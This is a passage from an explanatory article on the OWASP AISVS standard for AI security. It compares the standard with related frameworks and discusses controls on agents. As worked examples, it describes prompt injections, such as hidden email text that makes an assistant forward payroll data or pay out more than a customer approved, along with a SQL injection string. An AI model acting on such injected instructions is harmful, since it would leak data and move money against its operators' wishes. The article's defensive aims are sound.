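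The one-time number stops a malicious customer from presenting his genuine 40-dollar approval 23 times to collect 920 dollars. The expiry time limits how long an unused approval stays valid. Without it, if the shop settled the complaint with a voucher, an attacker could still use the old approval months later through another injection.

The April draft required the approval step from level 1, but the code, the one-time number and the expiry time only from level 2. A level 1 system could therefore have asked for approval of a 40-dollar payment and then paid out 900 dollars.

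None of this helps if the employee approves the 900 dollars without reading the request, because the payment then matches what she approved and the code is correct. OWASP's list of risks for agents includes "human-agent trust exploitation", according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. Showing the full details makes a mistake less likely, but somebody who handles 200 requests a day, nearly all of them genuine, will probably stop reading closely. Where the shop can state a fixed rule about amounts or recipients, that rule protects better than a person's approval and leaves fewer requests for people to judge.

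After the payment is made, the shop depends on its records. At level 2, the April draft required checks for unintended effects after each action. At level 3, it required tested ways to reverse actions where feasible. A good log would connect the payment to the email, the version of the refund rule and the employee who approved it. Investigators could then search for the same hidden text in other emails and see that the shop needs a stricter rule.

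### Teams that use hosted models

A company that uses a hosted model can't see the original training data or the weights, so it can't verify most of the requirements in the first chapter. *The first real standard for AI security* raises this objection and puts the share that such users control at "maybe 10%". That may be fair for the model itself but is too low for a whole application. Most of the checks on agents, for instance, concern software the company runs or configures.

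| Chapter | What the customer can check | What only the provider can show |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data that the customer adds for further training | Origin and screening of the original data |
| Supply chain for models | Which model and version the application requests | Origin and integrity of the weights |
| Model lifecycle | Its own tests before it switches versions | Release tests and undisclosed changes to the model |
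| Adversarial robustness | Attacks sent through the interface | Training methods and the privacy budget |
| The other eight | Most of the application, its permissions and its logs | Security and logging on the provider's servers |

The customer has to rely on evidence from the provider for everything in the right-hand column. OWASP suggests citing specific requirements of the standard during procurement. A customer could ask for test reports and an outside audit, and require in the contract that the provider give notice before changing the model.

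AISVS questions are best asked early. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) describes how the consultancy circulates AISVS questionnaires before or during implementation, with questions such as how a team decides to trust third-party models. Blueinfy reports fewer redesigns as a result but gives no figures. A customer that asks before signing can also choose another provider if the answers are poor.

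This only partly answers the objection. A small firm is unlikely to negotiate special terms with a large AI company and will usually have to accept its standard documents. A provider's statement that it screened its training data is also weaker evidence than a check by the customer or an independent auditor. An assessment of such a system should therefore list the requirements that the assessor tested separately from those that rest on the provider's word.

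Version 1.0 does not appear to separate the provider's duties from those of the deployer, the company that builds the model into its own product. The OWASP front page sorts requirements only by chapter and level, and the requirement tables have no column for the responsible party. The MCP chapter comes closest, because many of its draft requirements name either the client or the server.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, does make the separation for its own catalogue of AI controls. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) explain how a company that buys AI services should implement each control, across 18 domains. A separate volume, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*, covers some service providers. A team that uses the AISVS with a hosted model has to make the separation itself, preferably in an annex to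 the contract.

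## How the AISVS fits with other OWASP projects and outside frameworks

OWASP publishes several other documents on AI security, which are easier to tell apart by purpose than by title.

| Document | Question it answers | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | What are the most serious risks when a language model is part of an application? | Third version, August 2026 |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | What are the most serious risks when a model acts through tools? | December 2025 |
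| AI Exchange | How does each threat work, and which controls reduce it? | Updated continuously |
| AI Testing Guide | How does a tester examine an AI system? | Version 1 |
| Agent Control Standard | How can outside software inspect and restrict a running agent? | Version 0.1.0, May 2026 |
| AISVS | Which conditions must the system meet? | Version 1.0, June 2026 |

The two Top 10s raise awareness, but a system can't pass or fail them. OWASP based three quarters of the 2026 language model ranking on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on incident data, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The ranking reflects experts' concern more than recorded harm. The team collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection ranked first, although it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard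 to stop it, so few successful attacks reach public databases.

The OWASP AI Exchange, which Rob van der Veer founded in 2022, has 383 pages on threats and defences for every kind of AI, including rule-based systems, and also covers privacy. According to its *AI Security Overview*, the project contributed 70 pages each to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and prEN 18282, a draft European standard for the EU's AI Act. The Exchange refers readers to the AISVS if they want to audit an application against technical requirements, so a team would use the Exchange to choose its defences and the AISVS to check them.

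The AI Testing Guide is for developers, security testers and auditors, according to Cyber Compliance Watch, a website that lists security guidance. The guide overlaps most with the AISVS research wiki, but the wiki is more convenient for an AISVS assessment because it follows the requirements one by one.

The Agent Control Standard is a technical specification for the software that runs agents. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page, it defines "hooks" through which outside software can enforce safety policies. A hook is a point where the agent's software calls another program, for example to check an action before it happens. A bank that builds agents with two frameworks could write one rule against foreign payments and apply it to both. The specification offers a common way to connect the kind of policy engine that the April 2026 draft of the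 AISVS called for.

The specification originated outside OWASP. Fogel (2026), writing for Pillar, a security company that helped create it, dates its public release to 27 May 2026. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which also publishes both Top 10s, announced on 2 September that the specification had been donated to it. Microsoft has an Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so a test report should spell out the name.

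### Why an AI application also needs the ASVS

Suppose a shop's website has a form where customers type an order number. The program pastes the text into a database query:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '[text]'

In a SQL injection attack, a visitor might type `' OR '1'='1` to make the query's condition true for every row, so the page shows everyone's orders. The usual fix is a parameterised query, in which the database treats the typed text only as a value.

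This attack doesn't involve an AI model, so it falls under the ASVS. OWASP describes the AISVS as extending the ASVS's concepts to threats specific to AI. The March 2026 draft of the AISVS required protection such as parameterised queries only for text written by a model. The same faulty query would fail that requirement if a chatbot supplied the order number, but the requirement doesn't cover a form that a person fills in.

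A team that skips the ASVS can also lose the protection the AISVS gives. A policy engine might look up an agent's refund limit in the shop's database. If the faulty form lets an attacker change records as well as read them, he can raise the limit from 100 dollars to 10,000, and the engine will apply the new limit.

### From a listed risk to a requirement

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications. The term covers damaging actions that a system takes because a model's output was unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives its main causes as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

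An assistant that summarises a manager's email could have all of these faults. If one incoming message contains a hidden instruction to forward the payroll file to a stranger, each fault makes the attack easier. The April 2026 draft chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, had a kind of requirement for each:

| Cause | Fault in the email assistant | Requirement in the April 2026 draft |
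|---|---|---|
| Functionality | It only needs to read mail, but its tool can also send and delete | Policies restrict which tools the agent may use and with which parameters (level 1) |
| Permissions | Its account can open every mailbox in the company | Both the agent's permissions and the rights delegated by the user must allow the action (level 2) |
| Autonomy | It sends mail without asking anyone | A person must approve privileged or irreversible actions, including external notifications (level 1) |

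Judging by Beard's outline of the version 1.0 chapter, these kinds of requirement survived, though perhaps at other levels.

The draft was weakest on limiting functionality. It required a sandbox with the permissions "appropriate to the tool's function", but a tool that can send mail needs permission to send mail. The chapter didn't require the team to remove functions the assistant didn't need, so a team could keep the broad tool, write a permissive policy for it and probably still pass.

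The advice that accompanies the Top 10 is better here. OWASP recommends giving an agent as few tools as possible and limiting what each can do. Steve Wilson, who co-led the list and works for the security company Exabeam, recommends read-only tools in place of general connectors (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*). With a read-only mail tool, the hidden instruction fails even if the model follows it, and nobody has to notice a suspicious approval request. A team that has the AISVS should therefore still read the Top 10 while designing the system.

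### The earlier standard for language models

OWASP's Large Language Model Security Verification Standard, led by Vandana Verma Sehgal and Elliot Ward, came before the AISVS and had much the same purpose. It covers the architecture of applications built on language models, the models' training and lifecycle, their integration with other software, and storage and monitoring. The AISVS covers these subjects too and extends to other kinds of AI.

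In May 2026, OWASP still listed version 0.1, an initial draft dated February 2024, as the latest stable version of the earlier standard. That draft predates the specification of MCP, which has its own chapter in the AISVS.

Neither project's front page mentions the other standard, so neither calls the AISVS the successor to the older one, though that would be a natural description. A buyer who finds the older standard in a contract should ask to replace it with a dated version of the AISVS, because the older standard's requirement numbers belong to a separate list.

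### Overlap and MOSAIC

OWASP's AI projects differ in purpose but repeat much of each other's content. For instance, advice to require human approval before risky actions appears in both Wilson's remedies and the AISVS. Some repetition is useful, because a developer choosing a design and an auditor checking it need the same idea in different forms, but teams have to work out for themselves which passages correspond.

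On the AISVS front page, OWASP presents the standard as the source of detailed controls for both Top 10s. The 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications has an appendix that maps its risks to nine other frameworks but not to the AISVS, according to Invicti. The appendix includes the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of controls, so a reader who starts from the list of risks may find an outside catalogue without learning that OWASP has its own.

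A larger mapping, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 2026), connects 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. An earlier version covered 21 frameworks, including the ASVS, according to the *GenAI Data Security Initiative*.

Other organisations' guidance adds to the confusion. In April 2026 the AI Exchange and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, brought several of these organisations together at a forum near Washington, where they formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes a practitioner who opens ten documents and finds ten definitions of "AI risk". MOSAIC's members plan to agree on basic terms such as "safety" and "security", and to tell each other what they are writing.

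The AI Exchange also introduced a shared taxonomy, which was in beta testing when MOSAIC began. It runs on OpenCRE, an open catalogue that links related passages in different standards. A company with evidence for one framework could use the links to find similar requirements in another, but it would still have to compare the wording. For example, a taxonomy could put both the plain approval step and the cryptographically bound approval from the April draft of the AISVS under "human approval", although evidence for the first would not satisfy the second.

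MOSAIC's members remain independent, and it cannot make them agree. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2026) said that the worst outcome would be a map of initiatives in a standard format, plus some issues to align on. At best, he said, the field would achieve "one voice".

The AISVS is not a founding member of MOSAIC. CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project as the charter members from OWASP, and MOSAIC's website listed the same two in June. Both are OWASP flagship projects, which may be why they were included. Membership is open, and non-members can join the discussions on GitHub, so the AISVS team could take part later.

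### NIST, ISO and the Cloud Security Alliance

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance for organisations on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of their AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews that govern an organisation's use of AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it.

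Both apply to the organisation, whereas the AISVS applies to a particular system. A hospital could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still run an appointment assistant that shows one patient's records to another because a developer misconfigured its search. An AISVS assessment should find that fault, but it would not establish who is responsible for the assistant or whether the hospital should let it answer medical questions.

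The frameworks also help with choosing a target level, which the AISVS leaves open. A hospital that has already worked through NIST's framework would have grounds for choosing level 2 or 3. The risk analysis section of the OWASP AI Exchange can also inform the choice.

OWASP describes the AISVS as supplying the testable controls that NIST's framework "references". OWASP must mean controls in general, because NIST published the framework in January 2023, more than two years before the AISVS project began.

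The closest outside equivalent is the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The alliance released guidelines for version 1.1 on 22 June 2026, the same month AISVS 1.0 came out. Both are catalogues of numbered controls for AI, but the matrix includes far more about how a company operates. Its 18 domains include audit and the management of endpoints, such as employees' laptops and phones.

One control in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) requires independent assessments at least once a year. An auditor would check it by asking for the assessors' reports and proof of their independence. The auditor would check the AISVS requirement for a manual kill switch by asking somebody to use the switch and seeing whether the model stops. A company could meet the annual assessment control with a broken switch, although a competent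 assessor should report the fault.

The matrix suits a company better if it has to organise a whole audit programme or divide duties between a model's provider and its customers. The AISVS is more useful for the technical tests within such a programme. In its guidelines, the alliance already recommends drawing on NIST's framework and OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications when writing an audit policy.

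### Adoption by December 2026

There is little documented use of the AISVS so far. The clearest case is the questionnaires that Blueinfy sends to development teams. Beard recommends the standard to security executives as "practical, testable and vendor-neutral". Blueinfy and the firm Beard writes for both sell security assessments, and a new standard gives them a new service to offer, so their praise counts for less. Blueinfy's account is still evidence that somebody uses the AISVS in real projects.

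Figures for public interest are also modest. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has 866 GitHub stars, about twice as many as the AISVS had in August 2026. The 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications passed 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, though downloading a document takes far less commitment than assessing a system against the AISVS's 191 requirements.

No certification scheme for the AISVS has turned up, nor has any law or public procurement rule that requires it. OWASP names no body that certifies systems against the standard. A vendor's claim to be "AISVS certified" would be only as reliable as the assessor behind it, so a buyer should ask for the full assessment report, the AISVS version and the verification level. Outside bodies could build a scheme, as CREST did with the ASVS. OWASP's clearest route into European regulation is the AI Exchange's work on prEN 18282.

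There also appears to be no study of whether the AISVS makes systems more secure. Comparing incidents at companies that use it with incidents elsewhere would prove little, because the first companies to adopt a security standard are probably more careful than average. In a more convincing study, researchers would test the same systems before and after their teams met the requirements, using attacks the teams had not seen.
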